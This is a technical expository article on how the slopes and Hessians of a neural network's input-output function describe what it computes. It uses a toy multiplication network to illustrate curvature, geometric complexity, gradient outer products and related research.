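# The slope and curvature of a neural network's input-output function as a description of what it computes

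## Slopes, Hessians and what they say about a network's function

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and afterwards the weights usually stay fixed. The input-output function f(x) is what the network computes from an input x with its weights θ held constant. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values and produces one score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Here f is a single logit, except in discussions of the loss.

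The derivatives of a network's input-output function describe how it behaves near a given input. First derivatives give the rate at which the output changes with each input coordinate, and second derivatives measure curvature, or how those rates themselves change. Researchers have used both to judge how smooth a trained network is, how small a change to the input will change its answer, and which parts of an input it relies on. For instance, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) treats the gradient with respect to the input as a first-order description of the model's behaviour around that input, and highlights the pixels where the gradient is large.

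The word "geometry" causes some confusion in this literature because people use it for different objects. One is the shape of f over inputs, meaning how the output rises and falls as x changes while the weights stay constant.

Slopes and Hessians can also describe the loss as a function of the weights θ. The loss measures how badly the network does on its training data, which stay fixed while θ varies. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) is about this surface, as is the long argument over whether "flat" minima generalise better than "sharp" ones. Singular learning theory also deals with this surface, and its central number, the learning coefficient, measures how freely the weights can vary near a minimum without raising the loss much.

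People also speak of the geometry of activations, the numbers that hidden units produce. The activation vectors for many inputs may form clusters, line up along directions or lie on a curved sheet. Describing how these points are arranged doesn't require derivatives.

### A network that multiplies

A network small enough to work by hand keeps these objects apart. It has two inputs and two hidden units. One unit adds the inputs and squares the sum; the other subtracts them and squares the difference. The output is a quarter of the first activation minus a quarter of the second:

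f(x₁, x₂) = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] = x₁x₂

The square terms cancel and the cross terms remain, so the network multiplies its two inputs.

The slope, also called the input gradient, is the list of first derivatives. For several outputs, the slopes stack into a matrix called the Jacobian. Here the slope is (x₂, x₁). At the input (1, 2) it equals (2, 1), so the output responds twice as fast to x₁ as to x₂.

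The input Hessian H is the square matrix of second derivatives, with one row and one column per input coordinate. For the product it is the same at every input:

H = [0 1; 1 0]

The zeros on the diagonal mean that f is a straight line in either input alone. The 1s off the diagonal mean that raising either input increases the slope with respect to the other. Slope and Hessian together give the second-order Taylor approximation, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + slope·δ + ½δᵀHδ, for a small step δ. In a general network, the error shrinks with the cube of the step. For the product, the approximation is exact, and a step (a, b) from (1, 2) gives 2 + 2a + b + ab.

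Because H is symmetric, it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions along which it only multiplies a vector by a number, the eigenvalue. For a Hessian, each eigenvalue is the second derivative of f along that direction. The product of the two inputs has eigenvalue +1 along (1, 1)/√2 and −1 along (1, −1)/√2. It curves upward as the inputs grow together and downward as they grow apart, matching what its two squaring units compute. It does not curve along either axis.

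A critical point is an input where the slope is zero. The product's only critical point is the origin, which is a saddle because the Hessian's eigenvalues there have opposite signs. A critical point is degenerate if at least one eigenvalue is zero, in which case the second derivatives don't determine the local shape in the corresponding direction. The saddle at the origin is not degenerate because neither eigenvalue is zero.

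In the same network, two inputs can have the same activations but different slopes. The inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) both produce hidden activations (9, 1) and output 2, so an analyst who looked only at activations could not tell the inputs apart. The slope is (2, 1) at the first input and (1, 2) at the second.

### The Hessian and the curvature of the graph

Machine-learning papers often call the Hessian "the curvature". In differential geometry, curvature is a property of a surface, here the graph of f. For two inputs, this graph is a sheet in three-dimensional space with height f(x) above each point x. At each point, the sheet bends most in one direction and least in another. The amounts of bending in these directions are the principal curvatures, and their product is the Gaussian curvature, which is positive on a dome and negative on a saddle.

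For a function of two inputs the Gaussian curvature of the graph is

K = det H / (1 + ‖slope‖²)²

The product's Hessian is the same at every input, with determinant −1, but the Gaussian curvature K of its graph also depends on the slope. At the origin the slope is zero and K = −1. At (1, 2) the squared length of the slope is 5, so K = −1/36. The surface curves less where it is steep because a unit step in the inputs covers more than a unit of distance along it, which spreads the same second derivative over a longer path, and because the surface's normal tilts away from the vertical.

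*Hessian and Curvatures in Machine Learning*, a tutorial post, compares the Hessian with the shape operator, the matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures of a function's graph. The two are equal at a critical point. Elsewhere, the shape operator is the Hessian multiplied by the vertical component of the unit normal, 1/√(1 + ‖slope‖²), and by the inverse of the matrix that measures distances along the graph. The post proves this for the loss as a function of the weights, but the proof doesn't depend on what the function is.

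*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) omits the inverse metric in an appendix, where it gives each principal curvature as the Hessian eigenvalue divided by √(1 + ‖slope‖²). For the product at (1, 2), that formula gives principal curvatures of ±0.41 and a Gaussian curvature of −1/6. With the inverse metric included, the principal curvatures are about 0.08 and −0.35, and the Gaussian curvature is −1/36. The error has little effect on the paper's argument, because the largest Hessian eigenvalue in absolute size still bounds the largest principal curvature, and the main text uses the Hessian directly.

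For most purposes in machine learning, the Hessian is more useful than the curvature of the graph. Someone who reads slopes as explanations wants to know how much the slope changes when the input moves, and the Hessian gives this directly. For the product of two inputs, a step of length t from (1, 2) changes the slope by a vector of length exactly t, although the largest principal curvature of the graph at that point is only about 0.35 in size.

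### Rotations, rescalings and rewritten weights

A matrix with thousands of rows is hard to read, so people reduce it to single numbers. Common ones are the largest eigenvalue in absolute size (the spectral norm), the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) and the trace of H² (the sum of their squares, whose square root is the Frobenius norm). For the product of two inputs, these are 1, 0 and 2. The trace is 0 even though the function bends, because upward and downward bending cancel. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) therefore uses the trace of the squared Hessian to measure the amount of bending regardless of sign.

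Rotating the inputs changes none of these summaries. With new coordinates u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the product becomes ½(u² − v²). Its Hessian is now diagonal, with entries 1 and −1, but the eigenvalues, the trace, the norms and the length of the slope are unchanged. Individual entries of the Hessian can change. Here the off-diagonal 1, which represented the interaction between x₁ and x₂, has become 0.

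Rescaling an input changes the Hessian's eigenvalues and the trace of H². If x₁ is measured in units ten times larger, the function x₁x₂ becomes 10u₁x₂ in the new coordinate, its eigenvalues become ±10, and the trace of H² rises from 2 to 200. Standardising an image's pixels before training has a similar effect. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes this objection to judging a network by the size of its input gradient. An invertible preprocessing step can change the relative size of the gradient at each point, so the gradient's size means little unless the input space is specified.

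Multiplying a function f by ten also multiplies every eigenvalue of its Hessian by ten, but does not make f any less linear. To compare networks with steep and shallow slopes on equal terms, *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) divides the spectral norm of the Hessian by the length of the slope plus a small constant. Apart from the effect of that constant, scaling the output does not change this normalised curvature. In the paper's experiments it was stable between training and test samples, while the plain Hessian norm was not. However, it can become very large near critical points, where the slope is zero. For the product xy, it is about 0.45 at (1, 2) and would grow without limit towards the origin if the constant were not there.

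These numbers are all derivatives of f with respect to x, so changing the weights without changing f does not affect them. For example, doubling the incoming weights of the first squaring unit in the product network quadruples its activation, and dividing its outgoing weight by four cancels the change at every input.

The rewriting does change the loss as a function of the weights. Suppose the network perfectly fits a single training example, the input (1, 2) with target 2, under the squared-error loss ½(f − 2)². The second derivative of the loss with respect to the first unit's outgoing weight is the square of that unit's activation, which is 9² = 81 before the rewriting and 36² = 1296 after it. The second derivatives with respect to the incoming weights drop to a quarter of what they were.

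Dinh and colleagues proved a general version for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output the larger of their input and zero. Multiplying one layer by a positive α and dividing the next by α does not change the function. So for any minimum of the loss with a nonzero weight Hessian, there is another minimum that computes the same function but whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) attributes this problem to a distance measure on the weights that researchers assume without stating. Stating this measure and transforming it along with everything else gives consistent results. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) instead proposes interpreting sharpness in terms of the complexity of the learned function. In its synthetic tasks, both sharp and flat models generalised perfectly.

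### How a logit bends and how the loss bends

Even papers that take derivatives with respect to the input differ in which function they differentiate. Some use a logit and others use the loss. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the negative log-probability of a class, which is the loss the network would incur if that class were correct. Applying the chain rule twice gives the exact relation between the curvature of the logits and the curvature of the loss.

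Let z(x) be the vector of logits, p the probabilities that the softmax makes from them, and y the label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its first derivatives with respect to the logits are p − y, the residual. Its second derivatives with respect to the logits form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which does not involve the label. Write J for the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as Jᵀ(p − y). Differentiating again, the product rule yields one term from the change in p and one from the change in J:

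input loss curvature = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_c (p_c − y_c) · (input Hessian of logit c)

*Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) derives the same identity for derivatives with respect to the weights. The slope term on the left is called the Gauss–Newton term. It contains no second derivatives of the network and has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative curvature of the loss must come from the logit Hessians, each weighted by its residual.

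The product network makes the size of the effect visible. Let its output be the logit of a class A, and let a class B have a logit that is always 0. The logit Hessian has eigenvalues +1 and −1 at every input. The loss behaves very differently from place to place:

| Input | Correct class | Probability of A | Eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | 0.50 | 0.50 and −0.50 |
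| (1, 2) | A | 0.88 | 0.44 and 0.08 |
| (1, 2) | B | 0.88 | 1.36 and −0.84 |
| (3, 3) | A | 0.9999 | 0.002 and 0.0001 |

Changing the label at (1, 2) roughly triples the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian and makes the other negative, although the network is unchanged. At (3, 3), where the network is confident and correct, the loss is almost flat even though the logit is just as curved. Low curvature of the loss with respect to the input can therefore mean that the function is nearly linear there or that the network is confident and correct.

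The logit-Hessian term is weighted by the residual, so with squared-error loss it goes to zero as the fit improves, while the slope term remains. With cross-entropy, both terms go to zero, because the slope term's weight, diag(p) − ppᵀ, also vanishes as p approaches y. In the two-class case, both terms carry a factor equal to the probability of the wrong class, so which one dominates depends on the squared slope relative to the size of the logit Hessian. At (3, 3), the squared slope is roughly 18 times the size of the logit Hessian.

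Srinivas and colleagues state that the normalised curvature of the loss is always below that of the logits. This cannot hold in general, because when the logits are linear in the input their Hessians are zero, but the slope term in the loss's Hessian still makes the loss curved. In their experiments, Srinivas and colleagues found it more efficient to penalise the gradient norm, which controls the slope term, as well as the curvature.

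Raw logits also need care because adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's slope and Hessian by any amount. The loss curvature is unaffected, since g cancels out of both terms of the split. The difference between two logits is also unaffected, because g cancels there too. Srinivas and colleagues cite an earlier result of this kind, that logit gradients can be independent of a model's behaviour, as their reason for working with the loss.

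### The Hessian layer by layer

A difference of logits is what Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, study. They derived a closed formula for the input Hessian of a fully connected network of any depth, on the condition that its activation function σ is smooth. Layer I computes z_I = W_I a_(I−1) + b_I from the activations below it and passes on a_I = σ(z_I). For one logit of an L-layer network,

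H = Σ_I B_Iᵀ diag(F_I ⊙ σ″(z_I)) B_I, summed over hidden layers I = 1, …, L − 1

B_I is the Jacobian of z_I with respect to the input, F_I holds the derivatives of the logit with respect to the activations a_I, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

In this formula, each hidden unit adds a rank-one matrix built from the direction in input space to which the unit responds. The size of the matrix is the product of how sharply the unit's activation function bends at its current value and how strongly the logit depends on the unit. A unit therefore adds nothing if its activation function is straight around that value or if the logit doesn't depend on the unit.

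In the product network, W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second derivative of squaring is 2, and the outgoing weights are ¼ and −¼. The first unit contributes ½[1 1; 1 1] and the second −½[1 −1; −1 1], which add up to the Hessian [0 1; 1 0].

B and F are computed in two passes through the network. The forward pass starts with B₁ = W₁ and computes B_I = W_I diag(σ′(z_(I−1))) B_(I−1) at each later layer. The backward pass starts with F as the logit's row of W_L and works down through the layers, as in ordinary backpropagation. The formula also covers convolutional networks, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication.

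The slopes of early layers enter the formula twice, once on each side of the diagonal matrix, which makes depth matter. For a chain of one-dimensional layers f₁, …, f_L the algebra shrinks to

f″/f′ = Σ_i (f_i″/f_i′) · (product of f_j′ over all earlier layers j)

so steep early layers amplify whatever bending comes later. Srinivas and colleagues extend this to full networks as an upper bound. To keep the total low they limit the slopes of the linear layers and use an activation function whose bend is itself a trainable parameter.

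Singla and Feizi used their formula to bound the Hessian over all inputs. In a two-layer network, the only part of the formula that depends on x is σ″(z₁), and for sigmoid, tanh and softplus units σ″ stays within known limits. These limits give two numbers, m and M, and every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between them at every input.

Lower and upper bounds m and M on the Hessian's eigenvalues help determine how far an input must move before the predicted class changes. Finding the nearest point on the decision boundary is in general a non-convex problem. But if one adds a multiple η of f to the squared distance ½‖x − x₀‖², the sum is convex, and so easy to minimise, as long as η lies between −1/M and −1/m. (For the product, that means any η from −1 to 1.) The solution gives a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. Looser bounds give a smaller distance, and the bounds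 can be very loose for deep networks trained in the ordinary way, so "Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks" also penalises the bound during training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this method reached certified robust accuracy of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% with two, three and four layers. Training based on interval bounds reached about 45% at each depth.

### Measuring curvature without the matrix

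Researchers don't normally write out the full input Hessian of a large network. ImageNet images have over 150,000 input values, so the matrix would have more than 22 billion entries. Ross notes that penalising exact second derivatives, an idea he credits to Bishop in 1993, multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of input dimensions.

One can compute the product of the Hessian H with a chosen vector v exactly, using an amount of computation proportional to that of evaluating the network. The dot product of the slope with v is a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the input gives Hv. For the product network and v = (1, 0), the dot product is x₂, and its gradient, (0, 1), is the first column of H. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, credit Pearlmutter with the method in 1994.

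Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales it to unit length, which turns the vector towards the direction of strongest curvature. The method can fail to converge when the two largest eigenvalues have equal size and opposite sign. In the product network, for example, a vector that starts at (1, 0) alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Singla and Feizi therefore use power iteration only where they know that all the eigenvalues share a sign.

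Random vectors can also be used to estimate the total amount of bending, measured by the trace of H². If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Hv‖² over many draws approaches this trace. For the product network the trace is 2, and every draw with entries of +1 or −1 gives exactly that value. A draw with Gaussian entries has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so averaging a hundred draws reduces the error to about 0.2. The average of vᵀHv estimates the trace of H in the same way. For the product network, each draw with entries of +1 or −1 gives +2 or −2, and these average to the true value of 0 over many draws.

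The remaining approach uses only slopes. It takes the difference between the slopes at x and at a nearby point and divides it by the length of the step. Ross describes a version from Rifai and colleagues in 2011 that adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the input and averages the squared change in slope, divided by σ². As σ shrinks, this average converges to the trace of H². A large step mixes in higher derivatives, and a very small one increases rounding error.

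With smooth activations, Hessian-vector products and differences between slopes at two points should agree for small steps. In a plain ReLU network, the Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so Hessian-vector products return zero, while the difference between two slopes includes every jump in slope between the points.

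## The average slope as a measure of smoothness

A slope describes a network near one input. To describe a whole network, researchers average the squared length of the slope over a dataset and treat the result as a measure of how simple the function is. They reason that a function which fits the training examples and varies little between them is less likely to make errors on new inputs. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, named this average the geometric complexity. They wanted a substitute for the parameter count, which is a misleading measure of complexity for neural networks because a network with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly can still do well on new ones.

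### Geometric complexity and its relatives

For a network with logits f(x) and a dataset D,

geometric complexity = (1/|D|) · Σ ‖∇ₓf(x)‖²_F, summed over the inputs x in D

The squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, written ‖·‖²_F, is the sum of the squares of its entries. For a network with a single logit, it is the squared length of the slope. For the network that multiplies its two inputs, the slopes at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their squared lengths are 1, 1 and 2, so the geometric complexity on these three points is the mean, 4/3.

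A linear function Ax + b has the same slope everywhere, so its geometric complexity is the sum of the squared entries of A, whatever the data. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the input space, so its geometric complexity is the average of this sum over the pieces, weighted by the share of the data in each. For example, if a quarter of the inputs are positive, max(0, 3x) has geometric complexity 9/4. A batch with the same shares gives the same value as the full dataset, so geometric complexity takes little compute to track during training.

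The formula is a sampled version of the Dirichlet energy, which is half the integral of the squared slope over a region. For a function of one variable with shallow slopes, this energy is close to the difference between the length of the graph and the length of the interval beneath it. A curve with slope s has length √(1 + s²) per unit of input, which is close to 1 + s²/2 when s is small. At s = 0.5 the exact length is 1.118 and the approximation is 1.125, but at s = 10 they are 10.05 and 51. For functions of many variables, *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) uses the same approximation for the volume of the graph. Dherin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a ReLU network of three 300-unit layers, trained on ten points from a parabola. The network's function was close to zero everywhere before training, and during training its graph seemed to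 stay about as short as possible for the network's current error.

*The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by Dherin, Munn and Barrett, suggests that networks are biased towards harmonic functions, which have the least Dirichlet energy for given values on a boundary. Here the dataset serves as the boundary. The analogy works in one dimension, where the function of least energy through a set of points joins neighbours with straight lines. It fails with three or more inputs, and each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072. A narrow spike of height 1 and radius r has slope 1/r inside a ball whose volume shrinks like r^d in d dimensions, so its energy is proportional to r^(d−2) and becomes negligible as the spike narrows. A function that is zero apart from thin spikes at some of the training examples could therefore fit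 any labels with almost no energy. Low energy alone can't explain why trained networks find smooth functions, so the architecture and training procedure must also make spikes hard to reach.

Measuring the slope only at training inputs has a similar flaw. A function that is flat in a small region around every training example has a geometric complexity of zero, however sharply it varies elsewhere.

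The main alternative is the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the output can change anywhere in a region. Its square, multiplied by the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of outputs, is an upper limit on geometric complexity. Geometric complexity doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant in turn, because a function may be very steep where there are no data. The product x₁x₂ has an infinite Lipschitz constant over the whole plane, since its slope grows without limit away from the origin, yet its geometric complexity on the three points is 4/3. Dherin and colleagues consider this dependence on data an advantage, because a measure of complexity should take account of the task. They add that geometric complexity can be computed exactly, while only loose upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant are available for neural networks. However, geometric complexity gives no guarantee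 about inputs far from the data, which is a drawback when studying adversarial examples.

### Experiments on image classifiers

Dherin and colleagues tested their measure mainly on ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 using plain gradient descent without momentum or data augmentation. They varied one setting at a time and ran each configuration with three random seeds.

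| What they varied | Range | Other settings | Geometric complexity as the setting rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on squared weights, on each layer's largest singular value, or on the loss gradient | 0 to 0.1 | learning rate 0.02, batch 512, 10,000 steps | fell |
| Share of wrong training labels | 0 to 25% | learning rate 0.005, batch 16, 100,000 steps | fell |
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch 512, 30,000 steps | fell |
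| Batch size | 8 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.2, 100,000 steps | rose |
| Width | 1 to 128 filters in the first block | learning rate 0.8, batch 124, 100,000 steps | followed a double-descent curve |

In the experiments that varied learning rate and batch size, every network reached zero training loss, and the networks with lower geometric complexity had higher test accuracy. Dherin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training steps. Gradient descent with step size h approximately minimises the loss plus h/4 times the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the weights. Larger steps therefore favour regions where that gradient is small, and a theorem in the paper bounds the slope with respect to the input by the gradient with respect to the weights. The pattern also held with momentum, but with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, the effect of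 batch size on geometric complexity was unclear.

As a network gets wider, its test error often falls, rises near the width at which it can just fit the training set, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Geometric complexity followed a similar pattern, so past that critical width, larger networks had smaller slopes. When Dherin and colleagues plotted test loss against geometric complexity instead of width, they recovered the textbook U-shape, in which very simple and very complex models both do badly. However, the points are noisy, and the fitted curve is a degree-six polynomial, which can bend several times.

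The result on wrong labels is harder to read as support. Dherin and colleagues treat label noise as a form of regularisation, and they measured geometric complexity when test accuracy was highest. With noisy labels, that probably happens before the network has memorised many of the wrong labels. The result may show only that a network is flatter when its training stops early.

Learning rates, batch sizes and weight penalties change many properties of a network at once, so these runs don't establish that small slopes cause better accuracy. A cleaner test is to add geometric complexity itself to the training loss. Dherin and colleagues did this for a fully connected network on MNIST with five seeds per setting, and test accuracy rose as the penalty grew. They saw the same trend on ResNet18, but they used one seed and had to stop the runs before test accuracy peaked because the penalty made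 training so slow.

Earlier work had also linked small slopes to good generalisation. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) reported a correlation between generalisation and the size of the input Jacobian across extensive experiments. Dherin and colleagues note that, unlike them, Novak and colleagues differentiated the output of the full network, including the softmax, and averaged over test inputs.

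Measuring the slope at test inputs keeps a network from appearing smooth just because it is flat around its training examples. Measuring it after the softmax has a drawback, because the slope of a probability shrinks as the network becomes confident. In the two-class version of the product network, the slope of class A's logit at (3, 3) has length 4.2, while the slope of A's probability has length about 0.0005. So part of a correlation between small output slopes and good accuracy could come from confident correct predictions and have little to do with the shape of the function.

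### Transfer learning and language models

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, moved the measurement from the logits to the embedding, the vector of activations just before the final layer. In neural collapse, which often occurs late in training, the embeddings of images from each class cluster tightly around their mean, while the class means spread out evenly. This makes the classes easy for the last layer to separate. Earlier work had linked neural collapse to success in transfer learning, which means reusing a network trained on one set of classes for another set.

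The argument that small slopes produce tight clusters rests on the Poincaré inequality. For a suitable distribution of inputs, the variance of any smooth function is at most a constant c times its average squared slope. If the embedding changes slowly over the data, the embeddings of a class can't lie far apart. For k equally common classes, Munn and colleagues derive

collapse measure ≤ c · (geometric complexity of the embedding)/(k − 1) · Σ 1/d_ij²

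where d_ij is the distance between the mean embeddings of classes i and j, the sum runs over all pairs of different classes, and a low collapse measure means tight, well-separated clusters. Dividing by the squared distances also removes the dependence on scale. Multiplying every embedding by ten makes the geometric complexity a hundred times larger and each 1/d_ij² a hundred times smaller.

In experiments with VGG-13, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight penalties all lowered both sides of this inequality. Munn and colleagues then used it to derive a bound on classification error, which they report is fairly tight. But the plotted bound leaves out a term that depends on the Lipschitz constant. It also uses a value of c, about 1,000, that they estimated by comparing the two sides of the collapse inequality in their own runs,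 which gives only a lower limit on the true value of c. The plot therefore shows that the bound and the error rate move together, but it doesn't guarantee that the error rate stays below the bound.

To study transfer, Munn and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-18 networks on some classes of CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR for learning from few examples, and tested them on other classes with five labelled images each. Networks with lower geometric complexity on the original classes had tighter clusters and higher accuracy on the new ones. The theory applies only if each new class is a mixture of old ones, as "dog" is a mixture of breeds, and they acknowledge that this is hard to check in practice.

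They don't extend the result to language models. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, usually far more than its embedding has dimensions, so the evenly spaced arrangement of class means cannot exist. Token frequencies are also very uneven.

A recent test on sequence models found, by contrast, that penalizing the slope hurt predictive accuracy. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) reports adding a penalty on the Jacobian of the hidden states with respect to the input embeddings to two small models, SmallBERT and SmallStripedHyena, at strengths from 0.001 to 1. Over that range, a score for the stability of SmallBERT's hidden representations rose from 0.467 to 0.491, but predictive accuracy fell. The paper's explanation is that the penalty flattened distinctions the model needed to predict the next token. This is plausible, since changing one token can completely change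 what should come next, so the model has to respond sharply to small differences in its input. The evidence comes from small models, though, and the penalty acts on hidden states, so it doesn't directly contradict the findings on image logits.

### Variation is different from the amount computed

Despite the name, a higher geometric complexity doesn't mean that a network is computing more. The product x₁x₂ has geometric complexity 4/3 on the three points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The linear function 10x₁ has 100, although it ignores one input and only multiplies the other by a constant. The function sin(100x)/1000 oscillates about 16 times per unit of x, but its average squared slope is about 0.005, compared with 1 for the straight line f(x) = x.

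Defenders can reply that the measure was proposed for comparing functions with similar outputs. In the experiments, networks of one architecture learn the same labels, which roughly fixes the scale of their outputs, so the comparison is between more and less variable ways of fitting those labels. Dherin and colleagues' definition fits this reading, since they describe geometric complexity as a measure of the function's variability, which is also what the Poincaré inequality requires. Where scale is a problem, one can divide it out, as Munn and colleagues did with the distances between class means.

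This reply answers the comparison with 10x₁, but a problem remains even among functions that agree on the data. The product and the linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1 both have the values 0, 0 and 1 on the three points. The linear function's squared slope is 2 everywhere, which is higher than the product's average, so geometric complexity ranks the product as simpler even though it needs an interaction between its inputs. More data would limit this problem, because functions that agree on many points have less freedom to differ in slope, but average slope would still not count interactions.

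Geometric complexity is computed from raw logits, so it can also differ greatly between two classifiers with identical probabilities. Trained networks may rarely differ in this way, but the measure is still most useful for comparing networks that share an architecture, dataset and training recipe. It is of little use for describing what any one of them computes.

### The directions of the slope

The average squared length discards the direction in which each slope points. To keep it, one can multiply each slope, written as a column, by its own transpose, which gives a square matrix, and then average these matrices over the data:

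gradient outer product = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The trace of this matrix is the average squared slope, so for a single logit it is the geometric complexity. The eigenvectors are directions in input space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its direction. If the output never changes along a direction, the eigenvalue is zero.

Averaged over the three points, the gradient outer product of the linear function 10x₁ is [100 0; 0 0], whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 100. For the product x₁x₂ it is ⅓[2 1; 1 2], whose eigenvalues are 1 along (1, 1)/√2 and ⅓ along (1, −1)/√2. The matrix distinguishes a function that varies along one direction from one that varies along two, which the trace alone cannot do.

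The average gradient outer product does not show how the directions combine. The function ½(x₁² + x₂²) has slope (x₁, x₂), and on the same three points its average gradient outer product is ⅓[2 1; 1 2], the same as for the product x₁x₂. But only in the product does each input's effect depend on the other input. The Hessians do show this difference, since the Hessian is [1 0; 0 1] for ½(x₁² + x₂²) and [0 1; 1 0] for x₁x₂.

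Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues based a theory of feature learning on this matrix in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (2024). For a layer with weight matrix W, the product WᵀW determines which input directions the layer amplifies. They proposed that training aligns WᵀW with the gradient outer product taken with respect to that layer's input, so the layer comes to amplify the directions that most affect the output.

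Their recursive feature machine applies the same idea without a neural network. It starts with a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input from its distances to the training examples. It then computes the predictor's gradient outer product, uses this matrix to stretch distances along important directions and shrink them along others, fits again, and repeats. Under the ordinary distance, steps of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squared length 2. With the matrix for x₁x₂ on the three points, the first step still has squared length 2, but the second has squared length ⅔.

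### Directions that an architecture favours

Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, averaged the gradient outer product over inputs and over many networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They call the result, G, the average geometry. G describes the architecture, since no single set of weights determines it. They estimated G from 10,000 untrained networks.

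A tiny convolutional network from their appendix makes the effect visible. It takes three inputs, slides a filter with weights θ₁ and θ₂ across them, and averages the two results:

f(x) = ½[θ₁x₁ + (θ₁ + θ₂)x₂ + θ₂x₃]

For independent random weights of equal variance, G is proportional to [1 1 0; 1 2 1; 0 1 1]. Its eigenvectors (1, 2, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 1) have eigenvalues in the ratio 3 : 1 : 0. The last eigenvalue is zero because, when the input moves along (1, −1, 1), the contributions of θ₁ cancel, as do those of θ₂, whatever the weights' values. Training therefore cannot make this network respond to that direction. For fully connected ReLU networks, in contrast, Movahedi and colleagues prove that G is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the architecture favours no direction. Pooling, skip connections and self-attention can all make an architecture favour some directions.

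Their main demonstration uses a classification problem that looks easy. The two classes form two concentric circles in a plane inside a high-dimensional input space, and every other direction contains only random noise. A fully connected network with a wide enough hidden layer can learn the circular boundary regardless of how the plane is oriented. A standard ResNet18 rarely learns it when the orientation is random.

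Movahedi and colleagues built two datasets whose planes shared one axis, a direction along which G is large. In the first dataset, G was also large along the other axis, and the ResNet18 found the circle regardless of its starting weights and the order of its training batches. In the second, G was small along the other axis. The network reduced its training loss by fitting noise in other directions, and it failed on new examples. The two problems are identical apart from a rotation, and rotating the inputs doesn't change the length of the slope or the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A measure that ignores direction therefore could not have predicted which dataset the network would fail on.

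Movahedi and colleagues also studied how G changes when training begins. For fully connected networks with one hidden ReLU layer and squared-error loss, they prove that the initial rate of change of G aligns with the data covariance S, the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs. The absolute cosine similarity between the two matrices approaches 1 as the width and the number of inputs grow. For a linear convolutional network with average pooling, the rate of change aligns with GSG instead, which weights the covariance towards the directions that the architecture favours.

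The theorem ignores the sign of the initial change in G, which is negative. In linear regression with random starting weights, for example, the change is a negative multiple of S. The labels drop out of the average at that instant, so gradient descent just shrinks the random slopes along directions in which the data vary. The theorem therefore covers the moment before the network begins to pick up the features that predict the labels. The claim about the rest of training is a conjecture, the geometric invariance hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, G changes only along the leading eigenvectors of GSG throughout training and stays nearly fixed in all other directions.

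Most of the support for the hypothesis comes from CIFAR-10, which Movahedi and colleagues reduced to two classes, animals and everything else, with 5,000 images each. Early in training, the average geometry of LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet18 and a vision transformer was much more similar to GSG than two random matrices would be to each other. They then relabelled the images so that the class depended only on the image's component along one chosen eigenvector of GSG. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was lower for directions with smaller eigenvalues. It fell more sharply when the class depended on the square or the sine of the component than when it depended on the component itself. On synthetic data that varied about equally in all directions, a fully connected network generalised about equally well whichever direction determined the label.

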